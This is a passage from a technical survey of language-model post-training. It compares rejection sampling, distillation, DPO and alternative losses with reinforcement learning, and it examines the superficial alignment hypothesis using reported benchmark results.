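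On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the final model scored 72.5%, which was 12.5 points above a baseline fine-tuned to answer without reasoning and close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model thirty times as large. But the filter checked only the final answer, and each question had five choices, so bad reasoning could pass if it reached the right answer by luck.

In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to an assistant's answers, which no program can mark as right or wrong. They first fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the preferred responses from a dataset of human comparisons, and trained a reward model on the same comparisons. They then sampled up to 32 answers to each prompt, kept the highest-scoring one, fine-tuned the model on the answers they had kept, and repeated the process. The average score rose from 0.77 after the first fine-tuning to 2.29. PPO,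 then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, reached 2.08. The model also outscored the dataset's preferred responses, which averaged 1.87.

People also preferred RAFT's answers to those of this PPO model, by 66 to 14 with 20 ties. Against a PPO model with a weaker penalty for drift, the margin was only 44 to 32. The comparison somewhat favours RAFT, because memory limits forced the team to train only a small set of added parameters with PPO, while RAFT updated the whole model. RAFT's answers were also longer, averaging 156 tokens versus 128. The result still shows that training with the next-token loss can make good use of a reward model.

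### Does the source of the answers matter?

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) tested a simplified form of an earlier Google method called ReST, using PaLM 2 models on competition mathematics and programming. The researchers sampled 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and kept at most ten that reached the right answer, so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. They fine-tuned the base model on these solutions and repeated the cycle. Accuracy on mathematics rose by about six points.

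In their most useful experiment, the team used about 5,000 problems that had both a human solution and at least one correct solution from the model. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on one human solution per problem and another copy on one of the model's own. The copy trained on the model's own solutions did better, although the loss, the problems and the number of examples were the same. The team suspected that a model learns more easily from solutions close to what it would already write. So when SFT on human demonstrations does worse than reinforcement learning, the cause may be the demonstrations rather than the loss.

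Fresh samples also helped, but only modestly. Three rounds of sampling and training reached 41.9% accuracy on mathematics, compared with 40.3% for one round with three times as many solutions per problem. On programming, where the team had only 2,342 training problems, a second round made the results worse, which they attributed to overfitting.

Corrêa and colleagues isolated the filter itself. They had Qwen3 4B, a small model, solve 1,000 puzzles about rearranging stacks of blocks, then fine-tuned it on its own attempts for five rounds. In one version, they kept only valid solutions, and only the shortest for each puzzle. In the other, they kept everything:

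| | Puzzles solved at the start | Puzzles solved after five rounds | Attempts used in the last round of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 52.0 | 154.0 | 356 |
| Without the filter | 52.0 | 79.3 | 4,017 |

The versions started from the same model and used the same loss, so the filter caused the large difference. The smaller gain without the filter is harder to explain, because a model's predictions should already match the frequencies in its own unfiltered output. The team suggests that the extra training improved the model's handling of the puzzles' formal language and made it follow instructions more reliably. The team tested each version on the puzzles it was trained on, so the results are better evidence of the filter's effect than of how well the model would solve new puzzles.

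### How close filtering comes to reinforcement learning

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared filtering with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems, sampling four answers to each. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests:

| Method | Uses wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
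| No further training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT, which uses the plain next-token loss, achieved 88% of GRPO's improvement with the Qwen model and 84% with the Llama model. RAFT++ came closer, but it doesn't use the plain next-token loss, because it adds importance weights and limits how far they can move the model.

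RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, then slowed after about 100 rounds, and GRPO overtook it. RAFT++'s probabilities had quickly become concentrated on fewer answers, and Xiong and colleagues concluded that it was no longer exploring enough different ways to solve a problem. We would expect this loss of variety from the worked example. Ignoring wrong answers did hurt performance, but only slightly in this experiment.

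### Labelling text instead of discarding it

A developer can also keep the bad text and label it as bad. Korbak, Shi and colleagues did this from the start of pretraining in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). A classifier scored each sentence for toxicity, and the team put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. They trained the model on the marked text with the next-token loss, then generated text by starting from the "good" marker.

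In the worked example, labelling all thousand answers and then asking the model for a good one would give the same probabilities as filtering, 0.75 and 0.25. But the model would also have trained on the 600 wrong answers, marked as wrong. This partly answers the objection that next-token loss can't distinguish a serious error from a harmless variation, because the labels distinguish them even though the loss is still the same for both.

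Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. The models' text had an average toxicity score of 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after pretraining with the markers. Models trained with the markers did about as well as ordinary ones on standard benchmarks. Labelling from the start reduced toxicity much more than introducing the markers during fine-tuning. The team also tried discarding the worst-scoring text and changing the loss in several ways. Labelling gave the best balance between avoiding toxic text and keeping general ability, but discarding text was better at making models follow a Python style guide.

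These models were tiny even for 2023, and the same classifier labelled the training text and scored the results. Toxicity is also much easier to label sentence by sentence than helpfulness, which depends on what the user asked. The experiment shows that a model trained with next-token loss can learn from labelled judgements, but it doesn't show that labels alone would produce a good assistant.

### Learning from a model that rewards have shaped

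In distillation, a student model trains on answers written by a teacher model, so the judgement comes from the teacher rather than the student. Dong and colleagues tried this with GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. Training on its own best answers raised its average score from their reward model from −1.23 to 0.21, while training on the best answers the larger LLaMA model wrote during its own RAFT training raised it to 0.74. Singh and colleagues likewise found that a smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from a larger one's filtered solutions than from its own.

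The best-known examples are reasoning models from early 2025. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on answers generated with R1, without using reinforcement learning on the smaller models. Two other projects, s1 and LIMO, extended LIMA's approach from conversation to reasoning, fine-tuning on about a thousand worked solutions or fewer. Corrêa and colleagues describe the s1 model as having 32 billion parameters and learning from the reasoning of a much more capable Gemini model. LIMO's solutions came partly from R1 and related models.

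Developers now routinely build reasoning models and agents this way. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, report that developers typically get their worked solutions from frontier models or automated pipelines. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of agents that search for and combine information, describes how developers train weaker models on successful attempts by stronger ones such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Developers usually follow this SFT with reinforcement learning.

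Such data can be useful for reasons other than correctness. Yu and colleagues cite a finding that reasoning paraphrased by a language model can train a student model better than reasoning constructed by people, even when the paraphrase contains errors. Like Singh's comparison of human and model solutions, this suggests that part of the benefit comes from the text being easy for a model to learn. A successful distillation therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from the rewards used to train the teacher.

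### What these results prove

These experiments support the claim that the next-token loss is enough, at least for large improvements in reasoning and in producing answers people prefer, but they still relied on feedback. STaR and ReST needed known answers or tests, RAFT needed a reward model built from human comparisons, and Korbak's team needed a classifier. Singh and colleagues list the need for a reward function, written by hand or learned, among the limitations of their method.

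An earlier method they describe seems to be an exception because it uses no outside judge. It keeps the answer that most of a model's own attempts agree on, so agreement still serves as a test for choosing between attempts. The method works only where the model gives the right answer more often than any one wrong answer.

A small dataset can depend on a great deal of feedback. A model like R1 may have needed an enormous number of rewarded attempts in training before it could write the thousand solutions in such a dataset. The success of s1 and LIMO is good evidence that a capable base model needs few demonstrations to start reasoning at length, but it doesn't show that anyone could have obtained those demonstrations as easily without reinforcement learning.

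The same applies, though less strongly, to Alpaca's dataset. DaVinci003, which wrote the answers, had been trained with reinforcement learning, but nobody checked each answer before training, and a model that imitates a chatbot's answers can pick up their style without their factual accuracy. LIMA relied less on other models, though users' votes and its authors' choices shaped its data.

If every such choice counts as feedback, the claim that assistants need feedback is almost trivially true, because someone has selected nearly every dataset. A more informative question is whose attempts were judged. In rejection sampling, the judge sees the student's own answers and can remove the mistakes the student tends to make. In distillation, the judge sees the teacher's answers, and the student may make mistakes that the teacher never made. For LIMA's training data, the judge assessed text written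 by people.

Even a developer who trains only on web text may now be training on feedback about models' answers. Corrêa and colleagues point out that people are more likely to publish a chatbot's answer if it worked, such as code that solved their problem. When developers later collect that text for training, the users' choices have already filtered it, which acts as a reward that nobody designed. The team warns that this hidden reward could conflict with a model's safety training and would be hard for developers to inspect or control.

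## Whether fine-tuning adds ability or only brings it out

How much later training a base model needs to become a useful assistant depends partly on whether that training has to add abilities. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that the abilities are already there and training only selects a style. If so, a little next-token training should be enough. Otherwise, the model will probably need much more training.

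*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that pretraining sets the ceiling on performance, and that reinforcement learning, distillation and prompting can only bring out what the model has already acquired. This claim is hard to refute as stated, because whenever a model improves, a supporter can reply that it already had the ability.

### What would count as a new ability

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, base the distinction on what a model can produce in practice, within a limited budget of attempts and computing power. They need a limit because a language model gives some probability to every possible text, so without one it could already produce any answer. On their definition, training brings out an ability if it makes a behaviour more frequent that the model could already reach within the budget, and creates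 an ability if it puts the behaviour within reach for the first time.

Suppose a base model solves a certain problem once in 100 attempts. It will nearly always fail if a benchmark allows only one attempt, but in 500 attempts it has about a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once. Training that raises the success rate to 90% would greatly improve the model's score but, on this definition, would not add a new ability. If the base model had succeeded only once in a trillion attempts, a rise to 90% would count as a new ability.

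A higher score after fine-tuning doesn't show whether the model gained a new ability or already had it. To find out, researchers would also have to sample the base model many times, and their conclusion could depend on how many attempts they allow.

### More examples, better mathematics

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested whether a few examples are enough for tasks with checkable answers. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models with ordinary SFT on growing sets of examples, covering school mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take two steps to answer. Scores kept rising as they added examples, roughly according to the formula

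$$P = aD^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is the score in percent, $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the task. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, $a$ was 19.47 and $b$ was 7.66, so ten times as many examples multiplied accuracy by about 1.35. The fitted curve gives 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after the full 7,500. Coding improved more slowly, by a factor of only 1.10 for each tenfold increase.

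The formula can't hold indefinitely, since it would put mathematics accuracy above 100% after about 280,000 examples. But within the range the team tested, the models clearly kept improving beyond a thousand examples. The team also tested them on GSM1k, a newer set of similar problems, to check that leaked test questions hadn't caused the gains, and saw a similar trend.

They then compared two ways to spend a budget of 1,000 examples on Llama-3-8B. One copy of the model trained on LIMA's data and another on examples of the task itself. GPT-4o also judged which copy's answers were better, using the LIMA team's own instructions for judges:

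| Test | Accuracy after LIMA | Accuracy after task examples | Judge preferred LIMA copy | Judge preferred task copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Two-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On mathematics, the judge, GPT-4o, overwhelmingly preferred the model trained on LIMA's examples, which was usually wrong. If both measurements used the same answers, GPT-4o must have chosen a wrong answer over a right one on at least 16% of the problems. LIMA's examples had taught the fuller style that judges like, while the task examples had taught a terse format of sub-questions and calculations. On the two-step questions, though, the judge preferred the more accurate model.

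This result weakens any argument that infers ability from win rates, including LIMA's. But the task examples also taught the model how to lay out a calculation, which can improve accuracy by itself, so the result doesn't show that they created an ability.

Raghavendra and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by having GPT-4o classify the mistakes in wrong answers. Formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning and arithmetic mistakes kept falling. The total number of mistakes also tracked reasoning mistakes more closely than formatting mistakes. But the method partly produces this close match, because GPT-4o was told that each mathematics answer was wrong when it looked for faulty reasoning, and a wrong answer nearly always contains a reasoning or arithmetic mistake. The levelling-off of formatting mistakes is more informative,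 since it shows that accuracy kept improving after the model had learned the format.

The team also tested whether fine-tuning could add knowledge. They collected 100 news events that happened after the base model's training data ended and wrote two questions about each. One asked for a fact directly, such as who had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The other required another step, such as naming that singer's father. Fine-tuning the base model on the facts raised its accuracy from 8% to 65% on the direct questions and from 12% to 37% on the two-step ones.

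Fine-tuning can evidently add facts, but using them was harder. A copy that had first practised two-step questions on older facts reached 55% on the two-step questions after the same fine-tuning. When the team put the relevant event in the prompt instead, this copy reached 71%, compared with 34% for the plain base model. (The practised copy had already answered 32% of the direct questions before learning about the events, so it could probably guess some answers or had met some of the facts in pretraining.)

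### Changing only the last layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of post-training is superficial. They focused on a language model's final step, the output layer, which converts the model's internal representation of the text so far into a score for every possible next token. Changing only this layer can alter which tokens the model prefers, but not how the earlier layers process the text.

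The team took Llama-2 base models and trained a change to the output layer so that the model's predictions matched those of the developer's chat version as closely as possible. They left everything else as it was. The results on GSM8K were:

| Model | Base | Output layer changed | Developer's chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |

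The new output layer recovered 58% of the chat models' improvement on average, but it matched the chat models on tests of toxic and harmful answers. For comparison, the 7B model scored only 5.8% on GSM8K after fine-tuning on LIMA and 4.9% with the URIAL prompt.

One problem was to find the total cost of several boxes of pastries. The base model just added the prices per dozen. With the new output layer, it calculated the cost of each kind correctly but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model got the right total, $694. Chen and colleagues took such errors as evidence that reasoning depends on deeper changes.

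Their results also show that style is hard to separate from ability. Opening with "To find the total cost" and working in steps is a matter of style, but the model solves more problems that way. The output layer is also not an obvious boundary for the superficial part of a model. In Llama-2-7B it has about 131 million parameters, so a large change could count as superficial, while a small change to an earlier layer would count as deep.

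### Lambert's objection

Lambert objects to the hypothesis on different grounds, first in the Interconnects essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* and then in the textbook on RLHF. The gains from a few thousand demonstrations on tests such as AlpacaEval and MT-Bench do not always carry over to harder abilities. Lambert argues that this is why Meta would not train its chat models on LIMA's data alone. Base models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems also learn to write out long chains of reasoning and then score higher on a range of other reasoning tests, a change Lambert considers far from superficial.

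Yet Lambert agrees with much of the hypothesis. Under the essay's "elicitation theory", post-training mostly draws out abilities that the base model already has, though doing so takes a lot of skill and work. Lambert compares a base model to the chassis of a racing car, which a team keeps for a whole season while improving everything around it. For example, the Allen Institute for AI raised the average score of a small model, OLMoE Instruct, from 35 to 48 by changing almost nothing but its post-training.

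The essay even treats the success of reinforcement learning as support for the theory. Developers once fine-tuned models on as many as 14.3 million mathematics examples, and reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems could then produce better results. But the model makes many scored attempts at each problem, so a few thousand problems can still involve a lot of training.

In the textbook's November 2026 version, Lambert limits the theory further, expecting it to hold only for lighter post-training, given the growth of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek R1's post-training took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining. By 2026, a single experiment on how to scale up reinforcement learning could use 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. These figures measure the compute used in post-training, but they don't show whether it creates new abilities or brings out existing ones.

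### The length of the shortest program

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, by Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, replaces the words "style" and "ability" with a number of bits. For a task $T$ and a target score $\delta$, the team defines task complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches the target:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{length of } P : \text{score of } P \text{ on } T \geq \delta\}$$

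The definition of $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is the same, except that the program may also use a model with parameters $\theta$, whose size does not count toward the program's length. The difference between the two lengths is the information the model contains about the task.

A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems without a language model would presumably be very long, because it would have to interpret English, plan a calculation and carry it out. With a language model, the program might only have to load the model, give it two worked examples and print its answer.

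In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that many useful tasks require long programs without a pretrained model but only short ones with it. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many working programs and recorded the length and score of each. They wrote the programs in Python and did not count standard software libraries. They used three methods, based on earlier arguments for the hypothesis:

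- **Storing training data.** The program contains compressed examples, fine-tunes the model on them, and then answers the test questions.
- **Storing parameters.** The team fine-tunes the model in advance through an adapter, a small set of added parameters, and the program contains the finished adapter.
- **Storing a prompt.** The program contains compressed examples or instructions, as in URIAL, and puts them in front of each question without changing the model.

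The next-token loss determines how many bits it takes to store a text. A token the model gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10. Text that the model already predicts well therefore adds very little to the program's length.

### Half a kilobyte and six gigabytes

Before adaptation, three openly documented models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3-7B and Olmo3-32B, had accuracies ranging from 2.6% to 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. Most of that program was probably code, because the shortest programs mostly used prompts, and the script for a prompt takes 3,704 bits by itself. That would leave only about 650 bits for the stored text.

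Higher scores required much longer programs. Olmo3-32B needed about 1.2 million bits to reach 78.4%, so the last six points made the program about 275 times as long. On IFEval, all three models needed slightly more than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, to reach their best scores. On GSM8K, SmolLM3 kept improving up to about 50 billion bits, or 6 gigabytes.

Six gigabytes is about the size of SmolLM3, so that program apparently stored a complete new copy of the model's parameters. The true minimum is probably far lower, because in principle a program could store the team's mathematics training set, which compresses to about 30 million bits, and repeat the training that produced the new parameters. The 6-gigabyte figure therefore reflects the programs the team tried more than how much SmolLM3 had to learn.

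They also compared models at different stages of development. The best GSM8K score they could get from Olmo3-7B was 1.1% with random parameters and 67.6% after pretraining. Reaching 67.6% took a program of about 5 million bits. For the post-trained models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made almost no difference. They concluded that pretraining makes high scores possible and post-training makes them easy to reach.

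That conclusion is less secure for two reasons. First, developers had included training data for GSM8K and IFEval when post-training SmolLM3 and Olmo3, which the team acknowledged might explain part of the effect. Second, the "pretrained" versions came from the end of the first stage of training. SmolLM3 then trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens before post-training began, so some of the difference may come from this extra pretraining.

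### How well the definition answers the critics

The results of Raghavendra's team do not contradict the definition, because it includes the target score. A short program may reach 70% while 80% needs a much longer one, so scores can improve steadily with more examples. The answer to Chen's team is that changing the output layer is only one way to adapt a model, and a poor one. On Olmo3-7B, it produced longer and less accurate programs than the best alternatives did.

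But this answer to the critics also weakens the hypothesis. LIMA suggested that a rather small set of examples could be enough to tune a model. The new version is only that short programs can reach relatively high scores, and the team deliberately set no threshold for "short" or "high". Someone who considers a megabyte a lot of information can therefore accept every measurement and still deny that adaptation is superficial.

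The results also give the critics some support. No program, even at several gigabytes, raised pretrained SmolLM3 above 58.4% on GSM8K, while the post-trained version reached 82.8%. This gap would be expected if later training had added ability, but it does not prove that it did. Every measured length is an upper bound, and there may be a better program for the pretrained model that nobody has found.

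The team also could not measure how long the programs would have to be without any model. Solving word problems from scratch very plausibly takes a long program, but the experiments don't show how much of that length pretraining removes.

A short program, like a small set of demonstrations, can depend on a lot of data and feedback. An adapter may take up few bits even if the team trained it on all 395,000 mathematics examples, because only the finished adapter counts towards the program's length. The length also excludes the feedback used to build the IFEval training set. The team sampled answers from a version of Olmo3-32B that had learned to follow such instructions through reinforcement learning, then kept the correct ones.

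### Short programs can be hard to find

The length of a program measures how much information separates a base model from a better one. Even a short program can be hard to find, just as a 20-character password can be hard to guess. Lambert's point about computing power is therefore compatible with the new definition, since a developer might use 100,000 GPU-hours to find a change that fits in a kilobyte.

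Nor does a short description show that the next-token loss can find it. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K while adjusting only a few numbers, each of which controlled the strength of a fixed change to the model. Thirteen of these numbers take up 26 bytes. The team trained them either by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the right final answer, or with the next-token loss on the dataset's solutions:

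| Numbers trained | Reinforcement learning | Next-token loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

One setting of the 13 numbers gave 91% accuracy, but training with the next-token loss did not find it. Supervised fine-tuning worked best when the team trained at least a million parameters.

Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because the next-token loss trains the model to learn every detail of a demonstration, including its exact wording, which uses up the little capacity available. A reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt, but that bit is only about correctness. With more parameters, the model can learn both the useful and the irrelevant details.

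SFT trained on the dataset's solutions and reinforcement learning on the model's own, so the comparison changed the source of the text as well as the loss. The team notes that SFT might behave differently on the model's own outputs, so the result may not apply to rejection sampling. They tested only mathematics, on models already trained to follow instructions. Qwen's pretraining data may also have included similar problems, and Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters to match Qwen's performance.

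It is also doubtful that training the 13 numbers taught the model much reasoning. In a separate table, which takes its baseline from earlier work, the same Qwen model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, instead of 76%. A large part of the apparent gain may therefore come from the prompt or the answer format. Morris's team suggests that the model may already have the knowledge and need only a change of style, such as writing longer answers. However, training 13 numbers on harder problems also raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 64.6% to 74.6%.

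Plain reinforcement learning would also struggle with some tasks. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the model gets each step right one time in ten. It will produce a correct solution about once in ten billion attempts, so it would almost never be rewarded for the final answer. A program that checks each step and keeps the correct ones would need only about ten attempts per step, or a hundred in all. Li and Liu count this as creating an ability, because the search reaches solutions that ordinary sampling could not. A developer could then fine-tune the model on those solutions with the plain next-token loss.

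## Whether another loss gets more from the same data

Most comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning change the training text as well as the loss, as Morris's team did in its experiment with 13 numbers. To isolate the effect of the loss, researchers have to train on the same responses with different losses. A few recent experiments come close to doing this.

### The same weak answers, with and without a contrast

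Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, started from UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs. They removed every response from a model rated close to or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena. Even the preferred responses that remained came from models weaker than the two Llama assistants they then trained. They used either the preferred responses with the next-token loss, or the full pairs with DPO. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks:

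| Model | Before | SFT on preferred responses | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The fall after SFT is expected, since a model that learns to imitate weaker assistants becomes weaker itself. DPO's loss depends only on how the two responses compare, so the model could learn what made one better without having to copy it.

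DPO also used the rejected responses and the verdicts, so this experiment does not quite compare two losses on the same data. Both models had already been through Meta's full post-training, so it tests how to improve a finished assistant. Raghavendra's team found that DPO alone works poorly on a base model.

### Three headings are better than two

To see the effect of a contrast more clearly, Geng and colleagues chose a quality they could count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average before training. They then trained it on answers with fewer or more headings:

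| Training | Headings in the answers | Headings the model then wrote |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on answers with three headings lowered the model's average number of headings towards three. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, although no answer in those pairs had more than three. Reversing the preference lowered the average, and pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed it, so the difference in headings within each pair caused the increase.

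The result also shows how badly a contrast can overshoot. The model learned to turn nearly every word into a heading, which nobody would want. A pair shows the direction of an improvement but not where to stop, and DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens. DPO does penalise drift from the starting model, but evidently not enough here. (SFT overshot too, from nine headings to 24.6, which is harder to explain.)

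The team then tried the same approach on general quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the same 50,000 prompts. The 8B model's average score was 63.9 before further training. SFT on its own answers lowered the score to 62.7. DPO with its own answers marked as preferred over the smaller model's raised it to 64.3, and DPO with the preference reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but none of the training answers were better than the model's own.

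### Matching a much more expensive dataset

The method also worked at full scale. Geng and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 that had been through SFT only and replaced the preference data its developers had used. The developers had used models with 70 billion parameters or more and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score the answers. In the replacement data, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote every preferred answer and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct wrote every rejected one, so no judge was needed. The average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. The method also matched the original preference data for OLMo 2, another open model.

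These teachers were weaker than the student on average, but not on every benchmark. The 3B Qwen model scored 63.1 on MATH, twice the student's 31.2, so the student may have learned some mathematics from a better teacher. The GSM8K results are more convincing because the teacher scored lower than the student, with 66.2 for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and 76.0 for the student. Training the student to prefer that model's answers to those of a 0.5B model still raised its score to 79.8.

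Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, a larger difference in quality generally produced a better student, up to about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point scale. But training the student to prefer the 72B model's answers over the 32B or 14B model's made it worse. Both answers in each pair became less probable during training. DPO's loss allows this because the gap between them also grows when the rejected answer's probability falls faster than the preferred one's. If both answers are much better than what the student would write, lowering their probabilities pushes it away from good answers.

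By contrast, SFT, which uses the next-token loss, helped only when the teacher was stronger than the student, and it helped more as the teacher improved. Even so, the best DPO run with preferred answers from the 3B model gained more than SFT on the 72B model's answers. The student had already been through SFT on strong data, so more SFT may have had little to add.

### Why two weak teachers can help

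Geng and colleagues also prove that this can work in a much simpler model, a classifier that divides points into two classes. A vector of weights $\theta$ defines each classifier, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its weights and the true ones. The student trains on labels from a better teacher, $\theta_c$, and a worse one, $\theta_r$, raising the log-probability of the better teacher's label minus that of the worse teacher's. On average, each step moves the student's weights in the direction

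$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

The better teacher points closer to the true direction than the worse one, so the difference between them also points partly that way, however weak both are. The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors. In a space with many dimensions, these are usually almost perpendicular to the student's errors and at first do little harm. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers can improve the student when the space has more than 2,000 dimensions.

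The guarantee is modest. In that example, with all the errors exactly perpendicular, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%. If training continues indefinitely, it falls to 57%, below both teachers. The model with 81 headings went too far in much the same way. With ordinary log loss on the better teacher's labels alone, the student would reach about 82% if training stopped at the right moment, though it would eventually settle at the teacher's 70%. The proof therefore explains how a contrast between weak answers can help, but not why SFT on weak answers did so much harm to the language models.

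### Turning demonstrations into a reward

Jiang's team showed that SFT amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward only for an exact copy of the demonstration. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, give partial credit instead. The model writes eight responses to each prompt, and a separate network converts each response $y$ and the demonstration $y^*$ into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two:

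$$r(y, y^*) = \frac{E(y)\cdot E(y^*)}{\|E(y)\|\,\|E(y^*)\|}$$

A good paraphrase now earns nearly as much as a copy. The team took 100,000 demonstrations from each of two datasets, Tülu and Infinity, and compared SFT, RLSR and one followed by the other. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, using a small embedding network with 33 million parameters:

| Base model and data | SFT | RLSR | SFT, then RLSR |
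|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Tülu | 4.1% | 8.6% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Infinity | 14.9% | 11.2% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Tülu | 8.3% | 16.4% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Infinity | 21.0% | 26.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Tülu | 14.1% | 19.1% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Infinity | 37.1% | 35.9% | 45.3% |

RLSR alone beat SFT in four of the six cases, and adding it after SFT helped in all six. A larger embedding network, with 8 billion parameters, raised RLSR's result for the 32B model on Infinity to 42.2%, above SFT's.

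RLSR was a poor replacement for SFT where exact details mattered. On IFEval, Llama-3.1-8B scored 18.0 before training, 58.4 after SFT on Tülu and only 20.6 after RLSR. This is probably because ignoring a word limit or a ban on commas barely changes what an answer means, so it barely changes the reward. SFT followed by RLSR scored 62.7.

RLSR needs no new demonstrations or verdicts, but it still changes more than the loss. The model trains on its own responses, uses more computing power, and benefits from whatever the embedding network learned from other data. Wang and colleagues also ran SFT in different software, because SFT was unstable in their reinforcement learning software and produced repetitive answers. They used one learning rate for SFT on all three models. SFT on Tülu's data lowered Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score from 81.5 to 73.5, so a gentler version might have been a stronger baseline.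 The team could also have kept the response closest to each demonstration and trained on it with the next-token loss. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether RLSR's gains come from reinforcement learning or from the similarity score.

### Other ways to score a demonstration

It is also possible to change the loss and nothing else. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, trained on ordinary demonstrations but replaced $-\log p$, the loss for a token of probability $p$, with members of the family

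$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1-p^\alpha}{\alpha}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this becomes the usual log loss. At $\alpha = 1$ it is $1-p$, which depends on the plain probability.

The difference is that with log loss the model learns most from the tokens it considers least likely, while with plain probability it learns almost nothing from them. Training pushes up the output layer's score for the demonstrated token with a strength of $p^\alpha(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token and $\alpha$ is 0 for log loss and 1 for plain probability. For a token with a probability of 1%, the strength is 0.99 with log loss and about 0.01 with plain probability. At 90%, the two are nearly equal, at 0.10 and 0.09.

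Training on plain probability also removes an oddity in the reward that Jiang's team derived, which is divided by the probability of the demonstration, so unlikely demonstrations count for more. For a single token, the gradient of $p$ is $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$. The factor of $p$ cancels the division and leaves a reward of 1 for producing the demonstrated token.

Li and colleagues compared the two losses on demonstrations that the base models found easy, moderately hard and almost impossible to predict. The puzzles required models to read words drawn in large letters made of smaller characters:

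| Training data and base model | Average token probability before training | Score with log loss | Score with plain probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Medicine, Llama-3.1-8B | about 0.50 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

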